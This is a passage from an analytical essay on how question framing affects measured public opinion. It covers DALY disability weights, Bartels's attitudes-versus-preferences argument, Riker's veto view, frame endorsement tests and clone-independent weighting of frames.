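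For a value question, which way people revise their answers matters more than how often they do. If people whose answers differ between the "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" wordings reconciled them as often as the students did, the share of the public with consistent answers would rise from 59 to about 78 percent. Between 30 and 54 percent of that group could then answer "too little", depending on which answer people kept. The investment study cannot narrow this range, because the axioms of expected utility theory don't determine how much a country should spend on its poor.

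### Compulsory agreement in the 1996 Global Burden of Disease study

Unlike the students, the people who supplied values for the 1996 Global Burden of Disease study had to resolve any conflicts between their answers. The study measured ill health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. Each condition needed a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (death). Panels set the weights for 22 conditions in group sessions, and the researchers used these to assign weights to the rest. Most accounts describe the panellists as health professionals, although *Asymmetries of Poverty* calls them nonexpert but highly educated.

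The panels used a method called the person trade-off, which asks how many people in one group would have to benefit to match a benefit to another group. It came in two versions. One asked how many people with a condition, such as blindness, would have to live longer to match extending the lives of 100 healthy people. The other asked how many cases of the condition someone would have to prevent to match the same benefit to 100 healthy people. Call the answers *m* and *n*, and let *d* be the condition's weight, so that a year with the condition counts as 1 − *d* of a healthy year. The questions then imply

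100 = *m*(1 − *d*) and 100 = *nd*,

and therefore 100/*m* + 100/*n* = 1. Panellists whose answers broke this relationship had to change them.

Suppose a panellist thinks that preventing 700 cases would match extending 100 healthy lives. The weight is then 100/700, or about 0.14, and *m* must be about 117, so she has to accept that extending the lives of 117 people with the condition is no better than extending the lives of 100 people without it. If she insists that the lives count equally, *m* is 100 and the weight is zero, which means that preventing the condition has no value. A panellist could not hold both that a blind person's life is worth as much as anyone else's and that preventing blindness does a lot of good.

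Arnesen and Nord (1999), in *The value of DALY life*, argued that the requirement forced people to give answers that violated their ethical beliefs and devalued the lives of disabled people. If so, the weights came from the procedure and not from values the panellists already held. Arnesen and Nord had taken part in training sessions for a later European project and surveyed other participants to see whether they had the same impression. Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and colleagues, who ran the sessions, complained that the survey had left them out. Arnesen and Nord replied that the people in charge could not say how the sessions felt to participants.

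Essink-Bot and colleagues also defended the DALY itself. They wrote that its weights express how severe a condition is, not how much a person is worth, and that without such weights preventing disability would have no measured benefit. But they agreed that the two versions need not produce the same value, because "these are simply different questions". Mansley and Elbasha (2003) proved this formally in *Preferences and person trade-offs*. The required relationship holds only for people whose social values have two particular features. A perfectly rational person may lack these features, and making that person's answers agree can replace a true preference with a false one.

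Arnesen and Nord also quote an earlier claim, made in defence of the method, that people "prefer, after appropriate deliberation, to extend the life of healthy individuals". This is weak evidence, because under the procedure a panellist who gave any weight to preventing a condition had to end up favouring healthy people, whatever she thought before the session.

None of this shows how far the rule moved the 1996 answers. Figures from the later European project in *Cross-national agreement on disability weights* suggest that group discussion can change answers more than a consistency check does. For severe depression and severe asthma, average answers changed a great deal after panels talked and hardly at all after the checks. For quadriplegia, the two changes were the same size. By 2010, the Global Burden of Disease researchers had replaced the panels with household and web surveys of the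 general public. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* presents this as a marked improvement.

An organiser who uses the revision protocol should let respondents say that two frames ask different questions. If Benjamin and colleagues had required agreement, conflicts would have fallen to zero for all six principles, and nobody would have learned that some students had a lasting objection to one of them.

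## The view that no procedure removes the effect of framing

All of these procedures use answers given under particular frames to infer what the public wants. Bartels argues that framing effects are evidence that citizens have attitudes but not preferences, a distinction he takes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. If he is right, the public has no preferences for these procedures to infer.

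A preference, in this sense, is part of a complete and consistent ranking of policies, which most liberal political theorists assume people have. An attitude is looser, such as a dislike of waste or sympathy for people in need. Someone can sincerely hold many attitudes that bear on a policy without having combined them into a verdict, and the wording of the question then affects which attitudes they apply. Bartels does not think such people are foolish. On his view, the results for "welfare" and for "assistance to the poor" both reflect real attitudes, but there is no third, correct figure underlying them.

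Bartels uses abortion, on which Americans supposedly have firm views, to show that the problem is not limited to obscure issues. In a 1996 survey, about 40 percent said that the law should always leave the decision to have an abortion to the woman. Of these people, 39 percent favoured a ban on certain late-term abortions when interviewed again in 1997. This is weak evidence of framing, because the two questions concerned different policies, and Bartels concedes that the answers could be reconciled.

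Virginia Sapiro analysed a cleaner experiment. Half of the respondents rated their feelings towards "supporters of abortion" and "opponents of abortion", and the other half rated "pro-choice people" and "pro-life people". Both sides got much warmer ratings under the names they use for themselves, even from well-informed respondents. But the experiment measured feelings about groups of people, and opinions about abortion law may depend less on wording.

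### Which considerations to bring to mind

Bartels's main argument applies however common framing effects are. In the 1950 experiment, support for admitting Communist reporters doubled after people had thought about reciprocity. If the higher figure is better because people had considered one more relevant point, a question that raised two more should give a better figure still. A reminder about espionage might bring support back down, and one about the value of a free press might raise it again. No survey can mention everything someone might find relevant, so the organiser has to leave some considerations out, and Bartels asks by what standard one set is better than another.

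If people's preferences depend on which considerations they have in mind, the organiser cannot defend a set of frames as the best one by saying that it brings out their real preferences, because that assumes what it is supposed to establish. Frame endorsement is also open to framing effects, because the request to choose a frame has to be worded too. A respondent might pick "welfare" when asked which name describes the programmes more accurately and "assistance to the poor" when asked which name better reflects her values.

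Bartels does not expect discussion to remove the effect of framing either. James Fishkin's deliberative polls bring a random sample of citizens together with experts and moderators, and Fishkin takes their final views to show what the public would think with a better chance to consider the issue. Bartels doubts that a few days of "democracy camp" would reconcile people's attitudes to "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". His evidence is mostly indirect. He notes that New England town meetings seem to involve much false unanimity, with important decisions settled beforehand through informal networks. This is a reason for caution about deliberation in general, but town meetings, unlike deliberative polls, have no random sample or trained moderators.

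He concludes that we must judge frames on moral grounds, and that fidelity to preferences cannot be one of them, but he does not say what the grounds should be. One candidate is the Texas courts' requirement of fair notice, since a judge can ask whether a ballot question misleads voters without knowing what they want. Another is that a frame should not hide a consequence that one side cares about. Neither would settle whether to use "welfare" or "assistance to the poor" if both are accurate, but they would rule out some frames without assuming what people prefer.

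### Voting as an occasional veto

If nobody can supply such grounds, Bartels sees one obvious alternative, from the political scientist William Riker. Democracy would then mean only "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto" on what elites do, rather than popular rule. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2021) reproduces a passage by John Mueller that includes more of Riker's sentence, where Riker says that such a veto could still help in "preventing tyranny and rendering officials responsive".

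Riker reached this position by a different route. Dowding (2006) explains in *Can Populism Be Defended?* that Riker started from the problem of combining votes over three or more options. Suppose one committee member ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, another *b* over *c* over *a*, and a third *c* over *a* over *b*. Two of the three prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*, so whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. Different voting methods can also produce different winners from the same rankings. Riker inferred that no election result can count as the will of the people, and that the point of voting is to let citizens remove officials they are unhappy with.

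Ingham (2013) points out in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* that this argument would hold even if everyone had fully formed and rational political opinions. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had earlier attacked the idea of a popular will by claiming that individuals' opinions were incoherent, and Bartels's argument is closer to Schumpeter's. The difference matters for a yes-or-no question because, with only two options, majorities cannot go round in a circle as they do in the committee, but a change of frame can still reverse the result.

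Mackie (2009) objects in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy* that Riker's version of democracy amounts to removing officials at random, and that any justification for it has to appeal to the popular will or public good that Riker rejects. Dowding answers the charge of randomness by saying that Riker used "arbitrary" to mean only that a result need not reflect voters' sincere preferences. Elections can still discipline politicians if those who govern badly are more likely to lose office, even though some good ones lose too.

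Whether framing prevents this depends on the size of its effect. Suppose an official needs half the vote to stay in office. Across the frames a campaign might use, an official who has done badly averages 40 percent and one who has done well averages 60. If the frame moves support by 5 points in either direction, the bad official always loses and the good one always stays in office. But if it moves support by 20 points and both directions are equally likely, each official has an even chance of losing. A shift of 20 points is about half the gap in the welfare example. Governing well then doesn't improve an official's chance of staying in office, and Mackie's objection is correct.

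In a later book, Bartels seems less confident that voters have even this much control. In *Democracy for Realists*, he and Achen argue that voters do not control public policy, even indirectly, and that democratic theory should start from identity groups and political parties instead of individual preferences.

Ingham draws nearly the opposite lesson from Riker's paradoxes. If there is no collective will, it is hard to explain what it means for elected representatives to respond to the public. A referendum or citizens' jury is easier to defend without appealing to a collective will, because citizens make the decision themselves. Ingham writes about cycles, not wording, and citizens who answer a question written by a city council have only part of the control he has in mind. But his argument suggests that an organiser who gives up on finding the public's true preference can still have good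 reason to ask the public.

### Framing as part of representation

Some political theorists, known as constructivists, deny that the influence of framing is a defect. According to *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, they hold that people's interests and preferences are not fully formed before someone represents them, and that representation helps to form them. The idea goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who claimed that the people exists only in being represented by the sovereign.

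Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, applies this view to research on framing. She describes a "dilemma of democratic competence", in which researchers expect governments to respond to people's preferences and then find that those preferences depend on context. Bartels treats this conflict as a reason to doubt that popular rule is possible. Disch attributes it to the researchers' expectations, and proposes understanding representation as mobilisation. In Houston, for instance, Blum and Lanier would have been competing to form voters' opinion about the charter amendment, rather than distorting one that voters already held.

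This challenges the aim of combining frames as well as its feasibility. If campaigners spend ten years persuading people to think of a programme as help for the poor, a survey designer who gives equal weight to a question about "welfare" partly cancels their work. A constructivist could reasonably ask why the designer should have that power.

One worry is that any successful propaganda could pass as representation. Disch answers by judging legitimacy by reflexivity, roughly how far the political system encourages people to question the claims that others make on their behalf. Jane Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) similarly argues that newer forms of representation need several criteria, which concern the quality of deliberation in the system as a whole. Such standards can help to assess a country's press or party system, but they are hard to apply to a single ballot question.

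The constructive view is also more convincing about campaigns than about ballots. Lanier's opponents could answer his speeches with their own, but they could not put a rival question on the ballot, because the council controlled the only question on it. A constructivist can therefore accept framing in campaigns as ordinary politics and still object when one side writes the official wording.

### Whether a plain wording is neutral

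A simpler response to Bartels would be to remove the slanted language and ask a plain question. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, compared plain, or "stripped", questions with framed ones in a 1989 pilot study for the National Election Studies. The framed questions gave a short argument for each side before asking for an opinion, while the stripped questions offered the same answer choices without the arguments. One stripped question asked whether people favoured or opposed giving all employers the right to test workers for illegal drugs.

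Zaller expected the arguments to make answers more stable by tying them to particular ideas. Interviewers questioned people twice, and the next table shows how far answers moved on average between interviews. The scale had five points for aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and four points for the other issues.

| Issue | Average change with arguments | Average change without arguments |
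|---|---|---|
| Stealth bomber | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Oil drilling in Alaska | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Aid to the Contras | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Death penalty | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Drug testing of workers | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Stability rose by about 14 percent on average, which was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test. The bomber was the only issue on which the gain was significant by itself. For drug testing, Zaller also tried a question padded with extra words but no arguments. Answers to it moved by 0.50 points, almost as much as answers to the stripped version, so the extra length did not seem to help.

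The arguments had a more consistent effect on how many people had no opinion. That number fell on all five issues, and on the two where having no opinion had been common, the share fell from 23 to 16 percent and from 27 to 12 percent. But people who called themselves extremely liberal or extremely conservative gave much less stable answers when they heard arguments. This group was small, although Zaller had found the same pattern among students.

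None of this makes the stripped questions neutral, and Zaller did not claim that they were. He tested whether people repeated their answers, which they can do just as easily when the question is biased. The drug-testing question, for example, mentions a "right" for employers but not workers' privacy. The welfare example is clearer, because the answers differ widely even though neither version of the question contains an argument. Removing the arguments therefore does not leave the organiser with a single plain wording to use.

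Adding an argument for each side is not neutral either, because someone has to choose the arguments. Zaller wrote two framed versions of four of the questions and compared which kinds of people supported each policy. On two issues, the pattern changed with the framing. Religious conservatives were more likely than non-religious people to favour aid to the Contras, but only when the question mentioned communism. Working-class respondents were more likely than middle-class ones to favour drilling in Alaska, but only when the question mentioned petrol prices and layoffs. Both effects were about 1.8 times their standard error, so they would narrowly fail the usual two-sided test. The paired versions also often changed the arguments on both sides, so it is hard to know which argument mattered.

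### What a procedure can still do

In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) traces much of the pessimism about citizens to the conjectures that framing effects mean people base their preferences on arbitrary information and that elites often use framing to manipulate them. A procedure can reduce manipulation even if people's preferences remain arbitrary. When Houston's council can no longer settle a vote on affirmative action by choosing the wording, voters are better off whether or not they have a true preference on the issue.

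Anyone who gives this reply accepts Bartels's claim about preferences, but replaces the goal of discovering what the public wants with that of limiting what the question's author can do. The reply also partly meets his demand for moral grounds, since fairness between the two sides is a reason to prefer one procedure to another. It does not show which frames belong in the set.

A follower of Riker would add that the organiser can still choose the rule. In the welfare example, higher spending fails under a cross-frame average but could pass under frame endorsement. A city can reduce the room for manipulation by adopting one rule for all its questions before anyone knows which side it will help. Even then, officials who generally dislike change could adopt a rule that favours the status quo.

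Many questions are barely sensitive to framing, and this answers Bartels more directly. He claims that the kind of public opinion needed for popular rule "simply does not exist", although he also warns against overgeneralising from a few striking examples. Smith found that renaming space exploration made practically no difference to support for it. If 70 percent of people back a policy under every wording that either side proposes, it is reasonable to say that the public supports it, even if a few of them have no settled ranking. A new consideration could still change the result, but most conclusions about public opinion are provisional in this way. This does not, however, answer Bartels's argument for questions like the welfare one.

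Publishing the result under every frame can also be useful when the answers conflict. A review of *Democracy for Realists* published by the Independent Institute cites polls from before the 1991 Gulf War. Nearly two in three Americans were willing to "use military force", but under half would "engage in combat", and under 30 percent would "go to war". A president who saw all three figures would have had reason to expect support to fall once people thought of the operation as a war. Zaller similarly regards framing effects in general as substantive, not as measurement errors, as long as the frames reflect the language of real political debate.

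Bartels could accept all of this, because the range describes the attitudes he thinks people really have. But describing those attitudes does not settle what to do. The president still had to decide whether to attack, and the three figures gave no basis for choosing which of them should count.

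## Whether people's choice of a frame can be trusted

Frame endorsement would settle a conflict between frames by letting respondents choose between them. This works only if the answer someone gives after seeing every frame has more authority than the answers it replaces. One reason to trust the later answer is that the respondent knows more by then. But she may also be tired, stick with her first answer, or favor the more vivid description.

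Three tests can help tell these cases apart. If the later answer is a considered judgement, she should usually give it again after a month. She should also reach it whichever frame she saw first. And her answer should depend little on whether the organiser asks her to pick a frame, revise her conflicting answers or answer once after reading everything. An answer based on a settled prejudice could pass all three tests, so passing them doesn't prove that an answer is right. Failing one suggests that the answer partly reflects the procedure.

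### What happens when people see opposing frames

Most early framing experiments could not test whether people's choice of a frame can be trusted, because each participant saw only one side. According to Adam Brown's summary of Chong and Druckman's work, researchers overwhelmingly compared people who saw one frame with people who saw none, which exaggerated how much framing matters in real politics.

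Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) tested framing in conditions closer to a real debate. Some participants read only one description of a problem. Others also read the opposite description, or discussed the problem in a group that included people who had read it. Seeing or hearing the other side greatly weakened the framing effects and often removed them. The descriptions were equivalence frames, so participants who saw both could work out that they meant the same thing.

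Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested how framing affected adults' and college students' opinions on managing urban growth and on whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. They found that competition between frames "alters but does not eliminate" their influence, and that a frame's qualities mattered more than how often people encountered it. So giving two frames equal space doesn't give them equal influence. A respondent who reads both a story about one welfare cheat and a table showing that fraud is rare may remember the story better and answer with it in mind.

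The broadest evidence comes from *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), which combined the results of 138 political framing experiments. Overall, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but the effects were small in the more realistic studies, where frames competed. By the usual convention in psychology, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation and a small one about a fifth. In an evenly divided public with normally distributed attitudes, a medium effect would mean about 40 percent support under one frame and 60 percent under the other. A small effect would mean about 46 and 54 percent. The smaller gap is a large improvement, but it could still change the winner of a close vote.

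Amsalem and Zoizner also found that framing had negligible effects on behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring about campaigns, but less so about ballot questions and forms. At the company Goldin and Reck studied, changing the default shifted pension enrolment by 37 percentage points.

The effects may shrink because respondents compare the two frames and reject the misleading one, which is the judgement frame endorsement relies on. But Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts much the same result without that judgement, because people would average over the considerations that both frames raise. A smaller framing effect is consistent with either explanation. The competitive experiments also asked people for their opinion of the policy, not of the frames, so they bear most directly on the protocol in which people read everything and then answer once.

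### Stability over time

Some evidence suggests that answers given after reflection are slightly more stable. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study repeated their final choices slightly more often than their initial ones, and Zaller got slightly more stable answers from questions that included arguments than from plain ones. But the respondents whom Zaller and Feldman made stop and think gave answers that were no more stable than the rest. None of these studies tested whether people who chose a frame would choose the same one again later.

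An organiser might hope that individual changes of mind cancel out in the total. They do so only if equal numbers move in each direction, and that is unlikely when one side starts out larger. Suppose that in the welfare example 70 percent of the people who switch endorse "assistance to the poor". Support for "too little" is then 23 + 41 × 0.70, or about 52 percent. Now suppose that a month later 28 percent of the people on each side change their endorsement, roughly the rate at which the students' final choices changed. The share endorsing "assistance to the poor" falls to

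0.70 × 0.72 + 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.59,

and support for "too little" falls to about 47 percent. The same procedure, put to the same people, would reverse the result within a month even though nothing had pushed them towards "welfare".

A repeat interview with a few hundred respondents would cheaply measure how stable people's choice of frame is. It would probably overstate stability somewhat, since people may remember which frame they chose and choose it again to be consistent.

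### The order of exposure

Nobody can read all the frames at once, so one of them has to come first. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (2003), Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir tested whether people who think harder are less open to framing. When each person saw only one frame, the more thoughtful were affected as strongly as everyone else, but they gave more consistent answers when they met the same problem under both frames.

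Together, those two findings are a reason to doubt that consistency shows good judgement. If people's first answers depend on the frame and their second answers match their first, the first frame determines both. In the welfare example, suppose half the respondents see "welfare" first, and 23 percent of them say "too little". The other half see "assistance to the poor" first, and 64 percent of them say "too little". If everyone then notices the connection and repeats their answer under the other name, every respondent looks consistent, but the full 41-point framing effect remains. The organiser would find it only by comparing the two halves.

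The organiser can easily make that comparison by randomising the order. With 1,000 respondents, 500 in each order, a difference of less than about 6 percentage points could be due to chance, so the survey would detect a large order effect but might miss a small one that mattered.

Suppose the organiser finds that, after seeing both names, 45 percent of those who saw "welfare" first say "too little", compared with 52 percent of those who saw "assistance to the poor" first. The gap has shrunk from 41 points to 7, but the order still determines whether a majority says "too little". The order now acts as a frame, so the organiser must again decide whether to average the two results, which gives 48.5 percent, require a majority under both orders or use another rule. Averaging across a 7-point gap seems much easier to accept than averaging across a 41-point one, but frame endorsement was meant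 to make such a rule unnecessary.

The problem grows with the number of frames. With five frames, rotating the order so that each comes first once would show whether it matters which frame comes first, but it would show little about whether the order of the other four matters.

### Agreement between protocols

*The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks* (Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, 2010) gives a reason to doubt that people will make their answers consistent when they can review them. The fourfold pattern is a well-known finding that people tend to take risks for an unlikely gain or to escape a likely loss, and to play safe when a gain is likely or a loss unlikely. Harbaugh and colleagues found this pattern when participants put a price on each gamble, but not when they chose between the gamble and its average payout. The two methods gave conflicting results when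 the same people did both tasks, and still did after participants had a chance to review and change their decisions.

Pricing a gamble and choosing whether to take it are different tasks, so a discrepancy between the two answers is not strictly a framing effect. It is closer to a difference between two protocols. That is a concern here because picking a frame, revising conflicting answers and giving one final answer are also different tasks, and a respondent might do all three sincerely and reach different conclusions.

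A modest disagreement between protocols could decide whether an answer has majority support. If 60 percent of the people who switch favour "assistance to the poor" under one protocol and 75 percent do under another, support for "too little" is about 48 percent under the first and 54 percent under the second. None of the studies discussed here asked people the same value question under several of these protocols.

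Harbaugh and colleagues point out that their pricing task was more complex, so the strain may have made people's answers worse. If so, an organiser should prefer the least demanding protocol, which is probably a single answer after reading all the frames. But the students in Benjamin and colleagues' study did not favour their answers under simpler frames, so simplicity may not be a reliable guide either. Another possibility is that people need someone to point out the conflict, as Benjamin and colleagues did.

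### Choosing a procedure for its result

The most direct evidence on second-order choices concerns voting procedures rather than frames. Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, gave people a case in which two reasonable procedures lead to opposite verdicts. Of seven experts evaluating an employee, four say he is competent and four say he is motivated, but only two say he is both. The majority finds him competent and motivated if the experts vote on each quality separately, but not if they vote once on whether he is both.

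The 260 participants read the argument for each procedure side by side, rated both arguments and gave their own verdict. After two short unrelated tasks, they got the same questionnaire again, with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" in place of the positive words. The share whose verdict followed the separate votes fell from 61 to 45 percent, so at least 16 percent of participants changed procedure. In a second experiment, 244 other people judged whether an employee was competent *or* motivated. Three of seven experts saw each quality, but five saw at least one. Under the positive wording, 57 percent of participants followed the single vote, compared with 44 percent under the negative wording.

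People's ratings of the arguments changed by less than half a point on a five-point scale, but that was enough to switch the majority's preference in both experiments. Many people did not apply their reasoning from one case to the next, even though the two cases had the same structure and they had just thought through the first. Scores for kindness, concern for equity and enjoyment of thinking did not predict who would change. Bonnefon warns that whoever controls the framing may be able to steer people towards the procedure that suits them. If the same is true of frames, an organiser could slant the request to choose a frame as easily as the original question.

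The positive and negative questionnaires, however, described different employees. The wording changed but the experts' votes did not, so a man whom four experts call competent became one whom four experts call incompetent. Comparing across the two experiments gives a cleaner test of wording. Denying that someone is "incompetent and unmotivated" means saying that he is competent or motivated. If we read "not incompetent" as "competent", the experts' votes in the negative half of each experiment are exactly those in the positive half of the other. The next table rearranges the results in this way.

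| Experts' votes | Question | Participants reaching the verdict that favours the employee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 competent, 4 motivated, 2 both | Is he competent and motivated? | 61% |
| The same votes, stated negatively | Is he incompetent or unmotivated? | 56% |
| 3 competent, 3 motivated, 5 at least one | Is he competent or motivated? | 57% |
| The same votes, stated negatively | Is he incompetent and unmotivated? | 55% |

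With the votes held constant, the wording made a difference of 5 points in one case and 2 in the other, and both differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison is rough because it involves different people and the negative version always came second. Still, a simpler explanation that fits all four rows is that a modest majority gave the employee the benefit of the doubt each time and accepted whichever procedure allowed it.

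Bonnefon similarly suggests that people may worry more about wrongly excluding someone when asked whether he is competent, and more about wrongly including him when asked whether he is incompetent. Each procedure guards better against one of these errors. Choosing between them on that basis would be sensible if people did it knowingly, but Bonnefon could not tell whether they did. His earlier study, from 2007, also fits this explanation. Participants clearly preferred the single vote when it spared someone a job that nobody wanted, but the preference was much weaker when it denied him a job that many people wanted.

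On this reading, a change of wording doesn't easily flip people's views about procedures, but those views aren't really about procedures. The same may be true of people's choice of a frame. A respondent who wants more spending on the poor can see that she said so when the question called it "assistance to the poor", and endorse that name for that reason. It may well be correct to count her as a supporter of more spending. But her choice of frame then only shows indirectly what she wants now that she has seen both names, and it loses the special standing of a judgement about how the question should be worded.

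An organiser could make it harder for people to pick a frame because it favours their preferred answer by asking them for a general rule before revealing the topic. The rule might say, for instance, whether a question about public spending should name a programme or describe its purpose. People would then choose without knowing which answer their rule would favour. They might regret the rule once they saw its result, as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did.

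### Finding out which answer was the mistake

All three tests look at the later answer, but an organiser could instead try to show that the earlier one was defective. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) evaluates three ways of doing this for choices about risk, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information as the person, knew the person's aims and made no errors would choose something else.

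One method is to check whether people understood their options. Another is to ask them how confident they are in each choice. The third, called pattern matching, is to look for the same behaviour in a similar task that has a correct answer. If people behave alike in both tasks, the researcher concludes that the behaviour is a mistake in both.

In the main experiment, a typical task offered either a fixed sum or a chance of winning $30, with the fixed sum $1 above or below the gamble's average payout. Someone who cared only about the average would take the fixed sum half the time. The participants who had to describe their options before choosing took it 74 percent of the time. When Bernheim and colleagues cut all the chances of winning to a fifth of their original size, these participants were 15 percentage points less likely to pick the safer option. Under expected utility theory, that change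 should make no difference. Economists have long argued over whether such behaviour is an error or a preference.

The methods gave conflicting answers about whether the patterns came from error. Participants described their options wrongly only 11 percent of the time, and those who described them correctly showed more of both patterns, so the check on understanding gave no grounds for attributing the patterns to error. Pattern matching did give grounds for this, while the confidence measure implied that the people who failed to show the patterns were the ones making mistakes. An organiser who used these methods to decide which answers to discard would keep different people's answers depending on the method.

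Bernheim and colleagues trust the check on understanding most, although it missed a substantial share of wrong choices in tasks with a correct answer. Low confidence often meant only that people were unsure the gamble would pay off, or that they found the options almost equally good. Pattern matching mostly disappeared once the researchers excluded participants who had mistaken the tasks with a correct answer for gambles. Low confidence seems likely to be ambiguous on value questions too. A respondent torn between helping the poor and limiting waste may report little confidence in either answer without thinking she has made a mistake.

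Checking people's understanding is more promising, but it has limits. If someone says "not too little" because she believes that "welfare" takes up half the federal budget, an organiser has good reason to set that answer aside. But her next answer may also be unsound, since she may have other false beliefs that nobody asked about. Bernheim and colleagues say that their own methods can likewise justify ignoring a choice but can't show that a choice is sound. They also think it is worse to ignore a good choice than to accept a bad one, especially if a government will use the result to overrule people.

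Checking people's understanding has a further limit when the question is about values. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove that someone who fully understood her options, and chose well by her own standards, should have had a different aim. Two respondents may agree on what the programmes cost and whom they help but still disagree about whether "welfare" or "assistance to the poor" is the right description, and no check on their understanding will find an error in either of them.

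An organiser can still let respondents revise their answers without claiming that the revised answers are more accurate. A witness may correct the transcript of her own testimony because it is hers, even if nobody can verify which version is true. It is reasonable to let respondents do the same, if they know their answers conflict and are free to leave them as they are. But the fact that people's answers are their own is a poor reason to override the original answers of someone who declines to choose, or to apply one person's choice of frame to others.

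## How weights and duplicate frames change the result

A cross-frame average depends on how much each frame counts. In the welfare example, equal weights put "too little" at 43.5 percent, so it loses. Suppose someone now adds "help for the poor", and it draws the same answers from the same people as "assistance to the poor". The average becomes

(23 + 64 + 64)/3 = 50.3 percent,

and "too little" wins, although nobody's opinion has changed. A reworded copy of "welfare" would instead have lowered the average to 36.7 percent.

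More generally, if the frames under which 64 percent say "too little" have total weight *w*, and the frames under which 23 percent say it have the rest, average support is 23 + 41*w* percent. This exceeds 50 percent when *w* is above 27/41, or about 0.659. With one frame of each kind, equally weighted, adding a copy of the first raises *w* from 1/2 to 2/3, just above that threshold.

An organiser can cause such a reversal by accident. Smith compared three names that the General Social Survey tried in 1984, including "caring for the poor". Of the 484 people who heard that name, 328 (about 68 percent) said "too little". The survey dropped the name the next year. If we include 68 percent as a third value alongside the two illustrative ones, the equally weighted average is 51.7 percent, so the winning answer would depend on whether the organiser kept or dropped a name much like another one.

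### Independence of clones

An obvious remedy is to require that adding a duplicate frame never changes the result. The idea comes from Tideman (1987), *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, which applies it to candidates in elections. Tideman recalls being nominated for class treasurer at age 12, along with a girl named Michelle. He quickly nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have won a two-way race by 23 to 13.

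Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone from the ballot never changes which candidates outside the group win or whether a member of the group wins.

Clones hurt each other under plurality voting, as they did in Tideman's class, but they can help each other under the Borda rule, which gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Suppose three voters prefer *a* to *b* and two prefer *b* to *a*, so *a* wins three points to two. If a clone of *b* joins and everyone ranks it just below *b*, the three voters give *a* two points each and *b* one, while the other two give *b* two points each and *a* none. *b* then wins seven points to six. Some rules avoid both problems. Tideman proposed one called ranked pairs, which clones almost never affect,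 and *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) removed the remaining exceptions with a new way to break ties.

In a cross-frame average, a frame is more like a voter than a candidate, because adding one leaves the options unchanged. Its vote is the result it produced, so adding a copy is like letting that voter vote twice. We can still adapt Tideman's requirement. If *F* is a frame set and *f′* duplicates a frame in it, the procedure should choose the same option whether or not *f′* is added to *F*. A stricter version requires the average itself to stay the same, which matters if the organiser publishes it or needs a supermajority.

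### Ways to set the weights

The next table applies six schemes to the welfare example. The row for endorsements assumes that 60 percent of respondents endorse "assistance to the poor" and 40 percent endorse "welfare". The row for public debate assumes that newspapers use "welfare" three times as often as "assistance to the poor" and never use the added copy.

| Scheme | Weight of a frame | "Too little", two names | "Too little", with a copy of "assistance to the poor" |
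|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 / number of frames | 43.5% | 50.3% |
| Equal weights per cluster | 1 / (number of clusters × frames in its cluster) | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Weights that fall with similarity | Smaller if other frames are close to it | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Endorsements | Share of respondents who endorse it | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Public debate | Share of all mentions | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Median frame | All the weight on the middle result | 43.5% | 64.0% |

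Equal weights are the easiest to explain and the easiest to exploit, since each side can keep adding copies of its favourite frame.

Clustering groups similar frames, gives each group the same weight and divides that weight equally among its frames. Copies then only take weight from each other. But someone has to decide which frames belong together. If "caring for the poor" is grouped with "assistance to the poor", support for "too little" is 44.5 percent, and if it has its own group, support is 51.7 percent. Supporters of more spending would therefore look for a wording just different enough to count as a new group, while opponents would argue for merging it with an existing one.

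Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose weights that change more gradually. Their main application is combining AI systems' scores on a set of test tasks, some of which measure nearly the same thing. The designer places the tasks in a space where distance represents dissimilarity, and chooses a radius *r*. Every point within *r* of at least one task has a vote, which it splits equally among all the tasks within *r* of it. If *n*(*z*) is the number of tasks within *r* of a point *z*, and *V* is the total volume of all the points that have a vote, the weight of task *x* is

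*w*(*x*) = (1/*V*) ∫ d*z* / *n*(*z*), taken over the points *z* within *r* of *x*.

To apply this to frames, suppose they lie on a line and the radius is 1. "Welfare" is far from the other frames, and a rewording of "assistance to the poor" is a distance *d* from the original, where *d* is at most 2. "Welfare" then has a weight of 2/(4 + *d*). If the rewording also draws 64 percent, the results are as follows.

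| Distance between the two similar frames | Weight of "welfare" | "Too little" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 43.5% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 45.8% |
| 1 | 40% | 47.6% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 33% | 50.3% |

The result no longer jumps at a boundary, but an organiser can still move it in small steps. Four rewordings, each 0.5 further along the line than the one before, would end 2 units from the original. If each drew 64 percent, "welfare" would again have a third of the weight, and "too little" would win.

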